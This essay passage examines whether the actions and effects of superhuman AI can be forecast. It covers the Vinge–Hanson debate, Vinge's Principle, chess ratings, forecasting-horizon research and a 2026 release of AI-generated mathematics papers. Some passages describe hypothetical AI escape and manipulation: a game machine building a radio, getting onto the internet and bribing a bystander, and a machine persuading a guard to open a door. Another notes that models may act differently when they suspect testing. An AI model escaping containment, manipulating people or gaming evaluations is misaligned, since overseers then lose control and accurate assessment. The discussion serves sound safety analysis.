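Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that people rarely predict with certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone could see that it was very probable. Nielsen considers an event predictable if people have grounds for giving different probabilities to different outcomes.

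A useful forecast needs unequal probabilities, but they also have to be right often enough. A forecaster who says 80% about events that happen half the time earns an average Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Bostrom and Nielsen therefore had to show that they could do better than guessing. Mitchell Porter, another contributor, made the same point with a joke, announcing on the list that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. Bostrom's expanding sphere was among the possibilities he ruled out this way.

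Clemmensen denied that anyone could. He thought that for any action physics allows, no probability was easier to defend than any other. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably could not think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, although other people could. Clemmensen answered that for a black hole he could look up the literature or ask an expert. The cases do differ in that physicists have a theory of black holes and nobody had a comparable theory of superintelligence, but this does not show that nobody could develop one.

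Nielsen's own approach was to rule out possibilities. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and there are good reasons to think that both are impossible. A superintelligence would be subject to the same limit, so Bostrom's sphere could not reach anything 100 light years away in less than 100 years.

People can also discover new limits without new physics. In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so the limit had gone unnoticed for more than half a century.

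Other limits come from mathematics. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to work out the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary program can solve every case of this problem efficiently. A cleverer mind could revise physics if current theories were wrong, but a valid proof would still hold.

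Nielsen admitted that these constraints were "arguably not so interesting". They leave open almost everything people want to know about their future, such as whether they will have work or a government. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even today.

He argued more convincingly that a superintelligence might not take over ordinary life. "Feynman never ran for President," he wrote of the physicist Richard Feynman, meaning that very intelligent beings may not want to dominate everyone else, or may be unable to. People and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly need different things. If superintelligent machines filled a niche that people do not occupy, parts of human life would go on much as before and would be no harder to predict. Vinge liked the comparison and added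 that such machines might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind on Earth.

### More's surge

The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, and he agreed that it would be easy to speed up. But he argued that fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. A handful of them would make little difference to the world, and even millions working together would produce swift improvement without a sudden break. He thought the step to minds that were smarter, not just faster, might take years, decades or even centuries, because people already have human-level intelligence and have not learned how to increase it.

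He thinks even a sudden leap in intelligence would affect the world gradually. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and most of them would work at their usual pace. Businesses used computers for decades before economists saw much improvement in productivity, because companies first had to reorganize their work. Physical change would also take time, unless advanced robots and nanotechnology arrived first.

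More's argument is strongest for things like power stations and hospitals, which somebody has to build. It is weaker where he assumes that superintelligences would be few, because once one exists as software, its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that friction with the rest of humanity would hold superintelligences back. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure, and he doubted that they would depend on human cooperation for long.

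A surge would also leave much unexplained, because More was arguing about speed, and even slow change can be hard to understand. If he was right, however, forecasters could use physical facts, such as how long it takes to build a factory, to estimate the most a superintelligence could change in a year.

### What anyone could do with such predictions

The most precise of these predictions are not the most useful. Bostrom's sphere has a shape and an approximate speed, but hardly any decision that people face this century depends on whether a distant star is colonized in 200 years or 400. The track hypothesis includes almost no detail about the end state, but if it is even roughly correct, people have a strong reason to care who builds the first superintelligence and what values it has. More's surge is useful in a different way, since a government can plan to rewrite its laws as events unfold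 if it expects change over years rather than a weekend.

A prediction helps someone prepare if it favours one present action over another, even slightly. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and a good outcome is worth $1,000. The precaution is worth taking if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom's practical objection to Vinge's strong claim is that it would leave people no reason to steer. If the claim were true, they would have no reason to take even a precaution this cheap, because nobody could tell whether it would raise or lower the chance of a good outcome.

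A true belief can be discouraging, so the objection does not prove the claim false. People could also have reasons to act even if the future were totally unpredictable. Someone happy with the present world, for example, could try to delay the singularity without any idea of what lay beyond it. But the objection does show that the difference between very little foresight and none matters a great deal, and nobody in the exchange gave an argument that foresight would stop entirely.

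Hanson was more concerned about the effect on research. He wrote that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people, and that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for trying to analyse what would come after the singularity. He ended his comment by asking Vinge to rebuke those fans. The writer Damien Broderick warned that people who postponed the analysis because it seemed too frightening or too silly would lose their chance to influence the outcome.

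### Vinge's reply

Vinge gave up much of the position they were defending, though he did not rebuke them. He claimed only that creating superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that once it existed, it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

The second point is much milder than an opaque wall. It concerns progress, not the future in general, and only compares one period with another. Progress could become harder to understand while many forecasts still beat the base rate. Vinge said this "mild form" of his claim was still very credible.

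He still leaned towards the strong claim, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way. He said he had only some points that gave him an intuition against it, and that several of these depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, in particular that they would resemble distributed computer systems. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

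Vinge described one such superhuman mind, in which most activity might be unconscious, as it is in a human brain. Its self-aware, decision-making part might be no deeper than a person, but it would draw on an enormous amount of unconscious work and so seem like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a mind fairly easily. They might understand its aims but fail to predict its ideas, as they might with a gifted colleague.

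Vinge also conceded a point of detail to Nielsen. He had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He now agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would not be attainable. Vinge's suggestion was itself a sweeping prediction about what would follow the singularity, and Nielsen had corrected it using existing physics and mathematics.

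On the mailing list, Vinge ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff through finely distributed computer systems. The second most likely was that there would be no singularity, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of large software. He said he liked to speculate about the posthuman world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. In his reply to Hanson, he gave a more serious reason for speculating, which was that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were gradual.

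Vinge kept the word "singularity", however. On 19 September he agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the event as a horizon. But "horizon" reminded him of past technological changes, which people had been flexible enough to absorb, and it implied that the same person would be there before and after. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child contains the embryo in some sense, but few people would say the embryo had moved past a horizon.

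Hanson accepted the milder version, writing on 7 September that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked the word for some reason. Hanson granted that future minds might have radically different styles of thought, and he now considered timing the central issue. He said most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants could become very hard to imagine after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge was suggesting that this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and that AI might be only decades away.

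Vinge had defended this speed by arguing that machines would run simulations faster than people do, just as people run them faster than evolution does. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up with the processors involved. He objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might still have been too weak to matter, and that their effect could appear once they passed a threshold. Neither could settle this in 1998 because no machine had yet come close to a human researcher.

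Nine days later Hanson gave up trying to hold the discussion to Vinge's idea. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote. He had decided that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come when superhuman minds did, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept. This slightly understates the milder claim, because big changes can be easy to understand. But Vinge had offered no way to measure how understandable a form of progress is, so nobody could say how much worse than usual forecasts would have to be for him to be right.

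Vinge later returned to stronger language, telling *Reason* that events beyond the singularity were as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, Vinge placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, though he qualified this for a transition that took years. He again used the example of a goldfish, which could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. Hanson had objected ten years earlier that a goldfish cannot think abstractly about anything, and the same objection applies to the flatworm.

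## Whether a more intelligent machine must be unpredictable

Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for thinking greater minds would be beyond human understanding. There is, however, a short argument that people could not predict what such minds would do. Nobody can predict every move of a chess player who is better than they are, because anyone who did could make the same moves and play just as well.

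The article *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, makes the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. IBM's engineers, for example, had to give up knowing in advance where their computer Deep Blue would move in order to make it play chess better than they could. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

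### What the argument proves

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person can then make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

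The proof works only if the person predicts every decision, or at least every one that matters. Even a beginner can predict some of Deep Blue's moves. If an opponent takes its queen and it can take theirs in return, it nearly always will. Someone who predicted 36 of its 40 moves could still lose badly, because the other four might decide the game. Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot predict a superintelligence's actions "precisely and consistently", and accepts that they may do better than chance.

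The person must also work without the machine's help. An engineer with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict most of its moves by giving the copy the same position. This would be harder with a machine that ran a company, because the copy would need information about events that had not happened yet. A reader of Arbital objected that people could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. They could in principle, but it would take too long, which is also the problem with Hanson's argument about comprehension. At one position a second, a person would need more than 1,100 years to work through three minutes of Deep Blue's calculations.

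The argument does not apply to very simple tasks. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which people can learn to play perfectly. Even a perfect machine can only draw against someone who plays perfectly.

People have the same difficulty predicting their own thoughts. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot predict those thoughts exactly, but goes ahead because they will probably be aimed at winning. In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine that designed a more capable successor would similarly have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor would do.

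Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a given output. But the theorem applies to stupid programs as well as intelligent ones, and it does not prevent people from correctly predicting what a particular program will do. Yampolskiy acknowledges some contrary evidence from the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that people can predict the large-scale behaviour of some systems even when they could learn the details only by running the system step by step.

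### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky's thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* separates predicting what a machine will do from predicting how things will turn out. A beginner playing Deep Blue has to give a probability for each of the machine's 20 legal next moves. The beginner has no idea which is best, so gives each one 5%. This forecast is well calibrated, meaning that things given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, since exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, but it gives no information about which one.

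RandomBlue is a program that picks each move at random using the beginner's own probabilities. If it replaces Deep Blue, the beginner still gives each of the 20 possible next moves a 5% chance, and the forecasts for every other position also stay the same. Yet the beginner should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

Suppose the machine faces three positions in a row, each with 20 legal moves, only one of which avoids disaster. RandomBlue has a one in 8,000 chance (0.05³) of finding all three of these moves, whereas Deep Blue will probably find them all. The beginner cannot tell which moves they are, so gives each a 5% probability whichever machine is playing. But the beginner knows that Deep Blue tends to choose good moves and that RandomBlue chooses at random. The list of probabilities omits this knowledge because it covers only which move the machine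 will make, not how good that move will be.

A surprising move should also change the two forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose a stronger player thinks the machine has a 60% chance of capturing a pawn and a 1% chance of sacrificing its queen. If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, the player should become more pessimistic, because Deep Blue has probably found something the player missed. If RandomBlue does so, it has probably lost the queen for nothing, and the player should expect to win sooner.

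Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being confident of the result it will reach. The name is odd because the idea conflicts with Vinge's image of an opaque wall. Arbital says the idea "rejects the claim that we are epistemically helpless" about beings smarter than people.

### How confident a forecaster can be

Chess ratings show how much a difference in ability helps in predicting the result. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score is

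E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. At a gap of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and at 800 points it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. The last column of the table gives the average Brier score of a forecaster who uses E as the probability that the stronger player wins, assuming no draws.

| Rating gap (D) | Expected score (E) | Forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
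| 200 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A forecaster can predict the winner of a chess game from the two players' ratings alone, without knowing how to play chess. As the gap between the ratings widens, the winner becomes easier to predict, but the stronger player's moves do not.

*Belief in Intelligence*, from the Sequences, makes a similar point about Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would guess the same next move for either of them in any position, but would still expect Kasparov to win. The essay also describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor can't predict a single turn, and may not even know where in the city they started, but can confidently predict that they will arrive. Astronomers, by contrast, usually predict the positions of planets by working forward step by step from where the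 planets are now. The visitor can skip the steps because they know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the streets.

### When the result is predictable

Such predictions rely on four conditions:

1. The observer knows the agent's goal.
2. The agent has a large enough advantage to achieve it.
3. The domain is bounded, so the observer knows what kinds of action are possible.
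4. No equally capable rival is working towards a different result.

A chess game between Deep Blue and a beginner meets all four, but outside games any of them can fail.

IBM's engineers knew Deep Blue's goal because they gave it that goal. In most real cases, Yampolskiy notes, people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". Two people could agree that a machine had this goal and still expect it to pursue opposite policies on farming or free speech. Testing the machine may not show how it will act in the real world, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently during the test.

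An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still predict some of its behaviour. Arbital describes people finding a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Many different goals require energy, so people may be surer of an agent's intermediate steps than of its final aim. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver is going can still predict a stop for petrol when the tank is nearly empty.

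Even a known goal leaves open everything it does not specify. Kasparov could win a chess game in a vast number of final positions, but hardly anyone minds which of them occurs. Suppose that a machine's goal is to end malaria and that everyone rightly expects it to succeed. It might develop a vaccine, exterminate every mosquito or force millions of people to leave their homes. These futures are very different for the people concerned, and Vinge's Principle gives a reason to doubt that they could tell in advance which one to expect. Yampolskiy thinks that most ways of reaching any desirable state of the world are undesirable and unsafe. This is a more serious problem for foresight than the chess examples suggest, because people are affected by the means as well as the result.

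The second condition fails when observers overestimate the agent's advantage. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. While AlphaGo was winning the third game, Yudkowsky posted a piece about superhuman play that looks even to human observers until the machine wins. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and in a note added to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he admitted that the way it lost had at least partially invalidated what he wrote. AlphaGo won the match by four games to one, which would correspond to a gap of about 240 points on the chess scale, though five games are too few for a reliable estimate. With a gap of 800 points, it would have had only about a 5% chance of losing at least one of the five games.

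In some tasks, no amount of intelligence would give much of an advantage. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces the uncertainty is more than 200 million times larger, so an atom-sized error has grown as large as the disks. Even a superintelligence could therefore do little better than guess where the ball would go next. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts such limits but denies that they would stop a machine from outsmarting humanity. That seems right, because a capable planner can avoid plans that depend on such distant predictions, or correct its course along the way, as a driver does in a gusty wind. Chaos is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine will succeed when it can reach its goal in many ways.

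The third condition, a bounded domain, is the one most likely to fail with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might play, so for the novice the program is uncontainable on the board. It is still containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. But every game takes place inside the real world. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that turns some of its transistors into a radio, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. An observer who considered only the nine squares would have been wrong about which actions were possible.

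An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can win by using facts that people do not know, so that they would not recognize its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the eleventh century. That person could understand cooling a house with river water, but not why the air conditioner would work, because they would not know that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it.

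How often a more intelligent machine would surprise people depends on how well they understand the domain. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. Chemists know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no mind, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. People understand human psychology far less well, and the tricks that work on it have often surprised them. A machine trying to persuade a guard to open a door might therefore find a method that the guard's employers had never considered.

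Uncontainability makes only some predictions less reliable. An additional strategy can only make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, so if the goal is known, the prediction that the agent will achieve it is no less reliable. Predictions that the agent will fail, such as "it cannot get out of this building", suffer more because they are reliable only if the observer has thought of every way out. Uncontainability also makes side effects harder to foresee.

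The fourth condition fails when two equally capable agents have conflicting goals. The rating formula then gives each an expected score of 0.5, however capable they are, so a forecaster can predict the winner no better than by flipping a coin. Two superintelligences with known but conflicting goals could therefore make the future much harder to foresee than one would. An observer might still be able to predict some actions that either would take after winning, such as building more power stations. If the two bargained instead of fighting, Bostrom's economic reasoning might also help to predict the terms.

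### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics comes close to meeting three of the four conditions. The goal is to settle a stated question, the rules of proof are fixed and no rival is trying to prevent an answer. The fourth condition, that the machine is good enough, remains an open question.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers in which an internal model reported progress on open mathematical problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted its results into 372 groups. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special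 cases for another 27%. They report that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The model had made progress on problems that had defeated mathematicians, but on only about 9% of those it was given. Leech and colleagues note that the success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. A forecaster who relied on that figure would have expected about 1,800 results and earned a Brier score of about 0.21. Forecasting 9% for every problem would have earned a better score, about 0.08, but would not have identified which problems the model would solve. Knowing that a machine is better than people at mathematics is therefore not enough to predict what it will achieve, which also depends on how hard the problems are.

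An observer can also predict less from a mathematical goal than from a chess player's. Deep Blue's goal specifies the result, a win for Deep Blue, but a machine that sets out to answer a question may reach any answer, and an observer who does not already know the answer cannot infer it from the goal. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives examples from theoretical computer science. Researchers had never seriously doubted that programs with very little memory gain no power from making random choices, and the model proved them right. But on the unitary synthesis problem, a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected. Researchers might have predicted that the model's answer would be correct without being able to predict what it would be.

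Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method to show how far its success in mathematics would generalize. He thought the model could be a step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean in a domain where computers can verify the answers. AI has since continued to advance in other fields, but his distinction still matters for prediction. Someone who trusts a machine's proofs because Lean has checked them has no equivalent reason to trust its plan for running a hospital.

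### Checking without understanding

The October papers also show that people can check a result without understanding its proof. In one paper, the model proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement that Lean checks is only nine lines, according to Leech and colleagues. A mathematician can therefore read the nine lines, confirm that they express the right claim, and know that it is true without following the proof.

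Another paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers than a standard method does. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, described the central construction as "some alien craziness" in messages that her husband, Aaronson, published. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

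This is good evidence that people had not foreseen the model's methods, but weak evidence that they could never understand them. One day is a very short time to study hundreds of papers. Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and bad writing can make a proof baffling even when its ideas are understandable. She got some help from the AI model Astra, which worked out what one important component was supposed to do by combining claims scattered through the paper.

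Some of the methods were already familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that he was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold (a geometric space such as the surface of a sphere) with a construction from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over the long run. Sauer understood this tool better than almost anyone, so people can evidently understand how a machine works on a problem and still fail to predict what it will do next.

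Chess players have had decades to learn from moves they could not predict. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand, quoted in ChessBase's *Machine creativity*, said he had to learn that many moves he had thought ugly were very strong. He added that players had not discarded all the classical principles, but that the many exceptions were probably the hardest thing to learn. Mathematicians may come to understand the October proofs in a similar way, but Anand could study old games at leisure, while machines may produce new proofs faster than people can absorb them.

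The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have already had to deal with authors who may not understand their own papers. In the past, authors usually had to understand a problem to solve it, so a correct proof was good evidence of understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For 2027, the committee therefore limited each author to five submissions, decided to make all submissions public, and required a video in which at least one author explains the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but a human author must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

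The committee also forecast the number of submissions for 2027. The two previous conferences had each received about 800, and the committee had seen submissions to two similar conferences rise by 50% and 66%. It thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits. In November, STOC listed 1,665 papers. The forecast was slightly too low but far closer than the base rate of 800, and the committee did not need to understand any of the papers to make it.

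## How far ahead people can forecast, and what faster progress does to that

The STOC committee was looking only a few months ahead. Forecasts of events 10 or 25 years away often go wrong even when no superhuman mind is involved, and people need to know where these ordinary limits lie before they can recognize a limit that such a mind creates.

### Measuring a horizon

A Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecaster's ability. Someone who says every morning that there is a 1% chance of an earthquake destroying the city that day will score almost perfectly for years without knowing any geology. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with somebody who knows only the base rate:

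skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / base-rate Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1. A forecaster who matches the base rate has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. The forecaster who says 95% for half of the cases and 65% for the other half has a Brier score of 0.1375, compared with 0.16 for the base rate, which gives a skill of about 0.14.

To measure a prediction horizon, researchers can group forecasts by lead time, calculate the skill of each group and find the lead time at which skill reaches zero. The result will be imprecise, because when skill is close to zero, a few lucky or unlucky outcomes can make the measured skill positive or negative.

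### What the records show

Few old forecasts are precise enough to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for track records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. One forecast from 1964 gave 1972 to 1988 as the period when "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive, but included no standard of accuracy. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and their forecasts could rarely be compared with a baseline.

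Some of the precise forecasts look impressive. One made in 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But Muehlhauser points out that skeptics of long-range forecasting can list failures just as easily. The scoring method matters too. Researchers he commissioned marked a 1978 forecast wrong for predicting that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but they read the forecast as a claim about when the share would first reach 55%, which had happened in 1985.

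Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems, because everyone gives probabilities on the same carefully worded questions. In the Good Judgment Project, the more recent of two large projects of this kind run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. A chart that Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's article shows how often forecasters leaned towards the right answer. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance. The best performers, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Ordinary participants' forecasting horizon was therefore about a year, and superforecasters' was longer.

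In his earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock asked specialists to forecast politics and economics. He later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than that phrase suggests. By Tetlock's measure, experts' forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and 13% at longer lead times, mostly three to five years. The experts therefore failed to predict most of the variation even one or two years ahead.

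The project also included some forecasts for 25 years ahead, which Tetlock could not score in full until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, report the results. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast which national borders would change. Converting the published Brier scores into skill gives:

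| Questions and forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Borders, specialists and others | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The five-year figures for nuclear weapons are unreliable. Only one of the 42 questions had a positive outcome by then, so the Brier scores were tiny and rounding distorts the ratio. At 25 years, skill was still above zero in every row, so these forecasters had not yet reached their horizon. The table may understate their skill, because the baseline used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and a 9% chance to those that did not.

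If forecasting skill kept falling in a straight line from its values at 10 and 25 years, it would reach zero at about 32 years for borders and 70 years for the nuclear specialists. Two points are too few to make either number reliable. The difference between the subjects is more credible, because a bomb programme needs reactors or centrifuges that take years to build, while a border can move after a single battle.

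Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". The experts in the original project had trouble beating base rates even a few years ahead on faster-moving subjects, such as changes of leader and economic indicators.

The period was also free of nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. If somebody had used one, the specialists would have scored worse. A good record from calm decades is therefore limited evidence of how well the same people would forecast an unprecedented upheaval, which the arrival of minds greater than ours might be.

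### Chaos

One reason skill runs out is chaos, which also makes a pinball's path unpredictable after about a dozen bounces. Small errors in a weather forecast double, then double again, until the forecast is useless. If D is the doubling time, the horizon is

horizon = D × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Better measurements extend a forecast only slightly, because its range grows with the logarithm of their precision. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error that starts ten times smaller needs about 3.3 doublings to grow to the original size, so measurements ten times more precise add about 6.6 days. Measurements a hundred times more precise add about 13 days. To see a year further ahead, meteorologists would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

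The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this idea famous as the butterfly effect, and people often credit him with the rule that nobody can forecast daily weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) instead traces the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. It also cites a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that tenfold better starting data would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics from about ten days to about 15. A gain of that size implies that errors double about every day and a half.

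The limit could be stricter still if smaller errors grow faster. For example, the first halving of the initial error might extend the forecast by two days, the second by one day, the third by half a day, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed four days, however accurate the instruments became.

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched the weather that followed. In 732 forecasts from 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% every time. In a smaller set of 61, the forecasts kept some skill up to 33 days.

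This result is striking, but it relies on hindsight. Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to weather that had already happened, and they leave open whether forecasters could find such conditions in real time. When they gave the same starting conditions to another model, the error fell by only 21% at best, so some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own errors. Their work weakens the case for an absolute two-week limit, but it has not yet led to longer forecasts.

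A limit of this kind is a lead time rather than a date, so it moves forward as time passes. It applies only to some questions. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but anyone can say that July will probably be warmer than January. The limit also doesn't depend on who is the most intelligent being on Earth, since errors in a weather forecast would double just as fast if people were the only thinkers on the planet.

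### Knowledge that nobody has yet

New discoveries limit foresight in a different way. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the course of history, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
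2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism, the attempt to find laws that reveal where history is going, therefore fails.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food. A forecast can itself be new knowledge. When Karl Marx published his account of how capitalism would collapse, capitalists could read it and take precautions.

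Popper immediately added that his argument does not rule out every kind of social prediction. He gave the example of economic theories that predict what will happen under certain conditions. He was arguing against forecasts of whole epochs, and his argument does not show that forecasters must have no skill on particular questions.

In *Against Bayesianism*, a podcast interview with Walker, the physicist David Deutsch imagines somebody in 1900 trying to predict how the world would produce its energy. That person would have left out nuclear power, because foreseeing the discovery would have meant already making it. Even somebody who had magically learned of nuclear power might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and so prevent global warming, because they would not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it. Deutsch adds that nobody can know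 which parts of the future new knowledge will affect, and that even a forecast of the orbit of Mars assumes that nothing will intervene.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows rationally from present knowledge, from prophecy, according to a review in Times Higher Education. In a passage from the book on the website noah's notes, he writes that where new knowledge will significantly affect events, no good explanation can predict the outcome or even "the probability of an outcome". If he is right, nobody could justify a 70% forecast of such events any better than a 30% one, and much of what forecasting tournaments score would be prophecy.

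People can know general facts about those who produce knowledge without knowing what they will produce. A publisher cannot know the plot of a novelist's next book, but may know from the last ten that it will arrive on time and sell well. Similarly, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip needed techniques that engineers had not yet invented, but for decades the people who predicted the next doubling were mostly right.

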